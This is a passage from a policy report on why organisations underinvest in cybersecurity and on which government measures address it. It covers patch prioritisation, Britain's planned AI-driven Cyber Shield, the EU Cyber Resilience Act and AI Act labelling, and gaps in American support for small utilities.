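A company weighs the cost of security against its own losses and has little reason to count losses to others. The Council of Economic Advisers concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that companies can therefore rationally spend less on security than is best for society, and that weak security in critical infrastructure may cause especially large harm to others. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues calculated in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015) that counting the harm to others raises the optimal level of security spending by at most 37% of that harm.

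The gap can be much smaller than this limit. Suppose the hospital bears $20 million of its $50 million expected loss, while patients and neighboring hospitals bear the rest. If each million spent on defense halves the expected loss, the hospital will spend $4 million, while the best amount for society is $5 million. The 37% limit would allow an extra $11 million, but the shortfall is only $1 million.

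A small water utility that bears only $1 million of a $48 million loss would spend nothing on defense, because its first $1 million of spending would save it only $500,000. The best amount for society would be $5 million, which would lower the total loss to $1.5 million. In this model, the serious underinvestment occurs where an operator bears too little of the harm to spend anything, and public money achieves the most there.

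Operators can also spend too much. In Bier's model, when protection mainly sends attackers elsewhere, separate operators compete to be better protected than their neighbors. Each operator gains, but together they pay more than the protection is worth. Operators spend too little when their protection also benefits others, as when a company keeps its computers from spreading a virus. A government should therefore subsidize repairs and warnings that help other organizations before it subsidizes barriers that mostly divert attackers.

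Different parties should pay for different kinds of protection:

- *Operators* should pay for protection that mainly benefits them. A bank that bears its whole $20 million loss will spend $4 million without a subsidy.
- *Software companies* should pay for flaws they can fix more cheaply than their customers can. In Varian's total-effort case, the party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost should bear the costs that the failure imposes on everyone else. For a flaw in the hospital portal, that is usually its maker.
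- *Taxpayers* should help when the public bears most of the harm and the operator can't afford to prevent it, as with many small utilities. They may also have to fund the repair of free software whose volunteer maintainers have no revenue.

Liability needs a different design where security depends on the weakest link. If one clinic had to compensate the others for every break-in, the others would have no reason to protect themselves. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better. A court or regulator sets a required level of care, and only those who fall below it pay for the damage. But a town that can't afford the required level needs a grant as well as a deadline. The grant should depend on results, such as removing every controller from the open internet. Otherwise, the town may use it to replace money it would have spent anyway.

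Insurance could align some of these interests. Bier observes that an insurer of many buildings bears more of the total loss from terrorism than any single owner. Similarly, an insurer of 100 hospitals gains nothing when an attack moves from one customer to another, so it has a reason to reward measures that reduce total losses. Insured hospitals may take less care, but the insurer can limit this by making them bear part of each loss.

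### Can a partial shift toward defense do harm?

All of this assumes that a shift toward defense is good. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that it can reduce welfare when the two sides are states. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The winner of a war takes over the loser and no longer needs to arm against it.

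When defense has a large advantage, two states can deter each other with small armies, so peace is cheap. As attacking becomes easier, each state needs a larger army to deter the other, and peace becomes more expensive. Beyond some point, deterrence fails and they fight. But if attacking becomes easier still, welfare starts to rise again. Wars end sooner because fewer become stalemates, and states spend less on arms because being the attacker matters more than having the larger army. Welfare is therefore lowest at intermediate levels of offensive advantage.

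One of Bressler and colleagues' historical examples is China's Warring States period, which ended in 221 BC after better siege technology and military organization helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years. They urge caution, because leaders have often expected a quick victory and got a long war, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They stress that states do best when defense has a large advantage. In their model, every shift toward defense helps in peacetime, and a shift can do harm only if attacking is so easy that the states are already at war and the shift stops partway.

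The argument has little bearing on how to divide money among hospitals, utilities and banks. A gang that encrypts a hospital's records uses the ransom to pay for its next attack; it doesn't take over the hospital and end the conflict. If attacks became even easier, there would be more of them and no lasting peace would follow. The gang and the hospital also aren't in an arms race, which is what makes the middle of the U so costly.

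Varian's simpler contest between one attacker and one defender seems closer to the hospital's situation. As long as the attacker has more to gain relative to its costs than the defender does, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and cheaper defense at least saves it money. Once the defender has more to gain relative to its costs, the attacker gives up. Cheaper defense never leaves the defender worse off, though a small drop in its cost may not reduce successful attacks.

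The U-shaped result is more relevant to a defense ministry considering using AI to carry out or resist an invasion, but even then, the model assumes two equal states and a war that eliminates one of them. Cyberattacks alone don't conquer territory, so the result gives a ministry little reason to leave its country's power grid or water supply easier to attack.

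## Which weak points do current government measures address?

Deciding where money should be spent next is easier than making anyone spend it there. As of December 2026, government measures range from enacted, binding rules through funded programs and voluntary commitments to proposals not yet adopted. Much of what governments offer hospitals and utilities is advice.

### Choosing which flaws to patch first

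Most organizations learn of more flaws than their staff can patch, so they need a way to choose which to fix first. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. To be listed, a flaw needs an official identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The 2021 directive behind the catalog requires civilian federal agencies, but not hospitals or water utilities, to fix listed flaws by a deadline, originally two weeks for most new ones.

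There is some evidence that the catalog works. The security-ratings company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organizations fixed flaws listed in the catalog in a median of 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Listed flaws also tend to be serious and well publicized, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the catalog. Even 174 days is a long time to leave open a flaw that attackers are using.

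FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System to estimate each day how likely attackers are to exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. The scores come from a statistical model trained on past attacks and on clues such as whether exploit code is public. They are free for anyone to use, and no law requires anyone to use them.

A score describes attackers everywhere, so a hospital has to add what it knows about itself:

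expected loss = s × e × L

Here s is the score, e is the chance that attackers who use the flaw reach this hospital's copy, and L is the loss if they do. Suppose a laboratory computer with no outside connection has a flaw with a score of 40%, a 0.1% chance of being reached and a possible loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $400. A flaw in the login portal with a score of only 5%, a 2% chance and a loss of $4 million comes to $4,000. The hospital should patch the portal first, although its score is one eighth as high. (All these figures are invented.)

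Many low scores can also add up to a high risk. If a hospital has 200 unpatched flaws that each score 1%, and attackers' choices are independent, there is an 87% chance that attackers somewhere will use at least one of them within a month.

Both tools miss zero-days. In VulnCheck's early 2026 data, attackers had used almost a quarter of the exploited flaws by the day those flaws were published. A model trained on past attacks may also adjust slowly if AI makes previously difficult flaws easy to exploit.

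A larger gap is that many break-ins don't start with a software flaw. In Britain, 88% of incidents at large organizations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services, according to ITPro. A ranked list of flaws helps prevent the exploitation of public-facing applications and some exploitation of remote services.

### Britain's advice on the patch wave

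The NCSC has told British organizations to prepare for a wave of patches as AI uncovers old flaws. Its guidance, which has no legal force, advises them to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch the exposed ones first, switch on automatic updates where they can, and replace products that no longer receive patches.

The wave of patches seems to have started. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The catalog and the scores help the hospital that can install only three patches in a given period choose which three. Automatic updates could raise that number, which becomes more important as patches multiply.

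Even so, the NCSC doesn't expect faster patching to be enough. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, summarizes the NCSC's view that finding and manually patching every flaw can't keep up with the speed at which machines discover them. The long-term answer is technology that rules out whole classes of flaw.

The government also promotes Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections that include installing patches for serious flaws within 14 days. A new £2.4 million fund pays 75% of the certification cost for small and medium-sized firms. At an assumed price of £400 per certificate, the fund would subsidise 8,000 firms, well under 1% of British employers.

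Use of the existing services is growing. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that certifications rose by almost 20% in a year and enrollment in Early Warning, a free alert service, by 52%. Early Warning alerted 8,500 organizations that an attacker might already be inside their systems. These figures don't measure how many break-ins the services prevent.

Britain's main attempt at binding rules is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring new sectors under cyber regulation and give ministers powers to act. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) said in May that the government would carry the bill over to the next session of Parliament, and techUK still described it as a bill in November.

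### How much of Cyber Shield exists?

The NCSC intends Cyber Shield to relieve a different bottleneck, the time people take to respond. *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a program to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response. *Red agents* would search for weaknesses and *blue agents* would defend against attacks as they happen, much as human teams now do in exercises.

Control would be federated, with each organization running agents under its own authority and the agents cooperating across organizations. Owners, government bodies or regulators would set the limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* adds that the plan includes automatically scanning important British internet addresses and blocking malicious addresses nationwide.

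If an agent at one hospital flags an address as a gang's server, agents at every other hospital could block it within seconds. But if the address belongs to a cloud service that carries laboratory results, every hospital would lose access to its results just as quickly. A nationwide block has about the largest reach possible under the NCSC's criteria for automation. Trying the block at ten hospitals first would limit the damage from a mistake but give the gang more time elsewhere. Someone also has to decide whose limits apply when a national operation conflicts with a hospital's own limits.

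Most of this is still a plan. In May, GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said it had a "blueprint" and aimed to have the system running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. In July, the NCSC listed the capabilities it needed and invited potential partners. Under the current division of labor, the NCSC supplies the core platform and data, and companies build the defensive tools.

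The News' *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reports £60 million for Cyber Shield's first phase and £70 million for a separate center that will track vulnerabilities across the country. The combined £130 million is 54 times the Cyber Essentials fund. The comparison is a little unfair because a shared system might protect thousands of organizations that no certificate would reach, but only Cyber Essentials, the cheaper measure, already works.

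A related project, DROMOS, has got further. It uses frontier AI to search government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential issues. The number of flaws confirmed and repaired would be a better measure of its value. The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* calls cyber risk to the public sector "critically high" and lists old technology and fragmentation among the causes. Finding bugs doesn't remove the need to replace systems that their makers no longer support.

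In September, ITPro reported that the NCSC would soon publish an "AI for Cyber Defence" problem book, a list of questions for researchers. This research agenda is probably the AI chapter that the NCSC added to its existing research problem book in October. Among other things, the NCSC wants to know whether AI can examine a program and identify every network connection it could ever make. With that information, a hospital could tell in advance what a firewall change would break.

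Practitioners broadly welcome the idea of Cyber Shield but doubt that it can be delivered. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, a director at the security company Illumio points to old infrastructure, slow patching and the cost of running AI at this scale. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a cyber-training company, asks whether anyone will act on the findings or whether they will "disappear into the abyss". The growing number of vulnerabilities that Anthropic has reported but that remain unpatched suggests he is right to ask.

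Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing at CybaVerse, objects that breaches today mostly result from failures in basics such as passwords and login checks, not from sophisticated AI. The NCSC's evidence supports him. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, and it said in July that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real systems. His objection applies less to the planned national scanning, which could find exposed equipment that organizations don't know they have, though someone would still have to disconnect it.

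Timing is also a difficulty, because the NCSC expects criminals or states to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, but the five-year target for Cyber Shield falls in 2031. This gap is presumably why NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, joint guidance from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, still ranks security fundamentals above AI tools.

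### Maintainers and software makers

Volunteer maintainers mainly lack time to check reports and write patches. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on widely used open-source software, but few governments do this on a large scale. Company donations are small relative to the workload. The $4 million that Anthropic pledged to open-source security groups would provide about $900 per flaw if it were divided among the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch.

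The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could shift some of the work of fixing flaws in open-source software to companies that sell products containing it. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to report it to the maintainer and, if it writes a fix, share the code. This directly addresses the bottleneck in fixing flaws. Most volunteers who don't sell their software fall outside the act.

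The EU's Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in steps. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

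Binding rules seem justified here, because years of advice haven't eliminated even well-known flaws. Withers notes that MITRE identified 13 "unforgivable" kinds of flaw in 2007, all common, well documented and easy to detect. Most are still on its list of stubborn weaknesses. Nobody can yet measure whether the act works better than advice, because its main duties haven't taken effect.

The act will also take years to reach the most exposed equipment. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from its main duties unless somebody substantially modifies them, so a pump controller bought last year could run outside the rules until the 2040s. The act would cover a hospital's login portal, but medical devices such as infusion pumps are exempt because they have their own EU regulation.

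### Labels for AI-generated content

The EU AI Act addresses the difficulty of telling real content from fake through labelling duties that began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that offer AI generators must mark the output so that machines can detect it as AI-generated, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is one. An amendment gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

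Corsi and colleagues argue that labeling rules can help people judge what they see but may have little effect without enforcement. Enforcement is most realistic against large AI companies and established publishers, whereas a fraudster who clones a manager's voice is already breaking the law and won't label the recording.

### American help for infrastructure operators

Small American utilities are mainly short of staff, and federal help with this has shrunk. CISA, which offers free scanning and advice, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Congress created a $1 billion grant program for state and local cybersecurity in 2021, but planned it for only four years. A free scan can find a pump controller exposed to the open internet, but the town still has to pay a technician to go and disconnect it.

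Water systems also have few legal duties on cybersecurity. A 2018 law requires only systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, every five years. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check utilities' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and industry groups sued. The smallest systems, which are least able to protect themselves, therefore have the fewest obligations and no dependable funding.

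### Have governments taken up the researchers' advice?

Corsi and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments focus transparency and control measures on areas where offense has a large advantage, work with industry to fund defensive AI, and consider international agreements modeled on arms control. They also hoped a better understanding of the offense-defense balance would improve the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order weeks later, in January 2025. No arms-control treaty for AI exists. Governments have acted most on the recommendation to fund defensive research, and Cyber Shield is the largest example in this report.

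Withers's seven recommendations are more specific and address the US government.

| Recommendation | Uptake |
|---|---|
| Strengthen ordinary cybersecurity through government purchasing, accountability for failures and a capable CISA | Mostly not: CISA has shrunk |
| Fund AI research that helps defense more than attack | Partly: DARPA funds AI bug-fixing and the translation of old code into safer languages, but began both before Withers wrote |
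| Give CAISI, the federal AI testing center, permanent status, and give government the right to test frontier models | Partly: CAISI tests models, but Congress had not made testing compulsory by autumn 2026 |
| Fund enforcement of export controls on AI chips | Partly: Congress raised the responsible bureau's 2026 budget by about a fifth |
| Define reasonable care and liability for cyber harms from frontier AI | No federal law by autumn 2026 |
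| Help AI developers protect their models from theft | Mostly left to the developers |
| Promote international norms on responsibility for automated cyber operations | Still a proposal |

The testing recommendation matters because developers can end voluntary access whenever they choose. An earlier proposed rule would only have required developers to share the results of their own security tests, leaving them to decide how thoroughly to test. Withers recommends letting a government body run or order the tests, using training compute as a first filter for which models to examine. He concedes that compute is an imperfect guide to capability. The small models that persuade as well as large ones are one example.

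Withers wants a high bar for liability because frontier models have many harmless uses. His framework would cover only large-scale harm to people who had no part in using the model. Patients could have a claim if a gang used a negligently protected model to shut down hospitals across a region. A hospital could not use the framework if its own AI agent broke its firewall, because the hospital chose the agent and could have negotiated a contract.

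The two sets of advice differ on open-weight models. Corsi and colleagues single out the release of open weights as a company policy whose risks regulators should examine, while Withers would require stronger grounds before regulating them. A detailed map could narrow this disagreement by showing which attacks depend on abilities that criminals can get only from open-weight models.

### Where measures overlap and where they are missing

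Government and company efforts overlap most in finding and ranking flaws. DROMOS, Cyber Shield's scanning, Early Warning and Britain's new vulnerability center could all alert the same hospital about the same server. Some overlap is useful because different searches find different flaws, but the hospital would benefit from one combined list. Far fewer measures pay someone to fix the flaws, and none of those above focuses mainly on recovery.

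| Weak point | Main measures | Status | Gap or duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patches than staff can install | Exploited-flaws catalog, prediction scores, patch-wave advice | Catalog binding on US civilian agencies; the rest voluntary | Several ways to rank flaws, little help installing patches |
| Weak passwords and exposed systems | Cyber Essentials, Early Warning | Funded, voluntary | Overlapping warnings; the subsidy reaches few firms |
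| Slow response to attacks | Cyber Shield | First phase funded, mostly still planned | Due years after the attacks it anticipates |
| Overloaded maintainers | German funding, company donations, EU duty to share fixes | Funded or voluntary; EU duty enacted, applies from December 2027 | Too little paid time to review and repair |
| Insecure products | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Enacted; reporting duties in force, main duties from December 2027 | Leaves out medical devices and most older equipment |
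| Newly regulated British sectors | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposal before Parliament | No new duties until it passes |
| Small American utilities | CISA services, grants, risk assessments | Funded, with a legal duty only for larger water systems | Few people to do the repairs |
| Deepfakes and other false content | EU AI Act labels | Enacted and in force | Little effect on fraud or private messages |
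| Slow recovery | NCSC guidance | Voluntary | No dedicated funding among these measures |
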